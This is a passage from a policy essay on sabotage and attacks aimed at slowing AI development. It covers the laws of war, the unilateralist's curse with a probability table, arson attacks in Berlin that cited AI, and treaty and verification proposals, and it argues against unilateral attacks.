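During a war, armed forces may attack only military targets, must take precautions to spare civilians, and may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A data centre that runs military AI could be a lawful target even if it also serves civilians, but the attacker would have to take the harm to those civilians into account. A power station that supplies both an army and a hospital raises the same problem. Malware that spreads to any computer it can reach would break these rules if its users couldn't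 limit its effects, because they wouldn't be aiming at a military target.

An attack may also involve a third country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals. If China sabotaged an American company's data centre in the Gulf, for example, it would also be acting against the host state.

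### Acting alone

Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone might think that saving humanity justifies breaking the law and harming some people. That argument works only if the attack makes a catastrophe less likely, and a delay of a few weeks might change nothing. An attack could even increase the danger if it slowed a careful developer and let a careless one take the lead, or if governments responded by moving AI research into secret military projects.

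The person might also simply be wrong. This is the danger behind the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom described with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. Suppose an attack would do more harm than good, and each person able to carry it out has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If N people judge independently and any of them can act alone, the chance that someone attacks is:

1 − 0.95^N

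| People able to act alone | Chance that at least one attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

If the 20 people voted instead, and acted only if a majority agreed, the chance of a mistaken attack would be less than one in a billion. People read the same arguments and make the same mistakes, so neither figure would be so extreme in practice. But the risk still grows as AI gives more people the ability to attack.

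Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to the fact that others who could act have chosen not to. But a group that always waits for agreement may miss a chance to do something good. The case for waiting is strongest when one person can cause harm that nobody else can undo.

The curse also applies to governments under MAIM. Suppose two states each decide once a year whether the other's AI project is dangerous enough to sabotage, and each decision has a 5% chance of being a false alarm. Over ten years they make 20 decisions between them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary attack is again 64%.

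### Attackers who name AI

No public report describes malware whose makers said they wanted to slow AI. A few people who were accused of physical attacks or claimed responsibility for them have mentioned that aim.

In September 2025 arsonists burned power cables at two pylons in south-east Berlin and cut off about 50,000 customers, some for more than two days. An anonymous letter said the target was the technology park in Adlershof and listed AI among the industries there, along with arms, robotics and space. On 3 January 2026 another fire destroyed cables near a gas power station in the south-west of the city. About 45,000 households lost electricity in freezing weather, some for more than four days. A letter in the name of the Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, criticised the fossil fuel industry and complained about the energy that AI consumes.

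AI was only one of several complaints in both letters, and neither gave the danger of superintelligence as the main reason for the attack. The fires mostly harmed residents and local businesses, and there is no evidence that they delayed any important AI project. The attacks show that some people are willing to cut off a city district partly because of AI, and can do it without malware.

Fear of AI itself appears to have motivated an attack on a person's home, rather than on computers or the power supply. In April 2026 police in San Francisco arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Prosecutors said he had carried a document opposing AI.

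### Agreed limits instead

Most people who want to halt advanced AI campaign for laws and treaties. The best-known proposal involving force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who called in 2023 for an international moratorium on training the most powerful models. According to MIRI, he wanted signatories to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how governments would enforce a public agreement, which is very different from one group secretly releasing malware.

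MIRI suggests that states draw their red lines much earlier than under MAIM, when advanced chips are produced or concentrated in large data centres. Chip factories are easier to monitor because there are so few of them, which also made them seem a tempting target in the 2019 survey. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory and check where they went. MIRI admits that its proposal would delay some of the benefits of AI.

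A treaty would also change the legal position. At present, a country that trains a powerful model usually isn't breaking any agreement. If it had signed a treaty against doing so, other members could respond to the breach with measures that would otherwise be illegal, as long as they didn't use force. Airstrikes would still need another legal basis.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that agreements and sabotage belong together, because rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it. They see MAIM as a step towards a system of inspections. Rendall and colleagues prefer to start with cooperation. They think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into one. The two governments are at least talking. AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, according to Lonergan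 (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

New hardware might help states check each other's promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in mechanisms that could assure other states about how the chips' owner uses them. A state might guarantee, for example, that its AI development would not undermine anyone else's nuclear deterrent. Such a broad promise would be hard to turn into a rule that a chip could enforce, and the millions of chips already in use may lack the necessary features. A mechanism that could restrict or disable chips would also be an attractive target for malware.

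Disagreements about inspections have limited treaties before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws lessons for AI from arms control and begins with the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but not tests underground.

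An AI treaty could have a similar gap, because better algorithms are harder to detect than large data centres. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶, which is a hundred times that limit. If algorithms kept improving about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a run at the legal limit could match what a run of 10²⁶ operations does now within about two and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, but inspectors would find that research much harder to check than the number of chips in a building.
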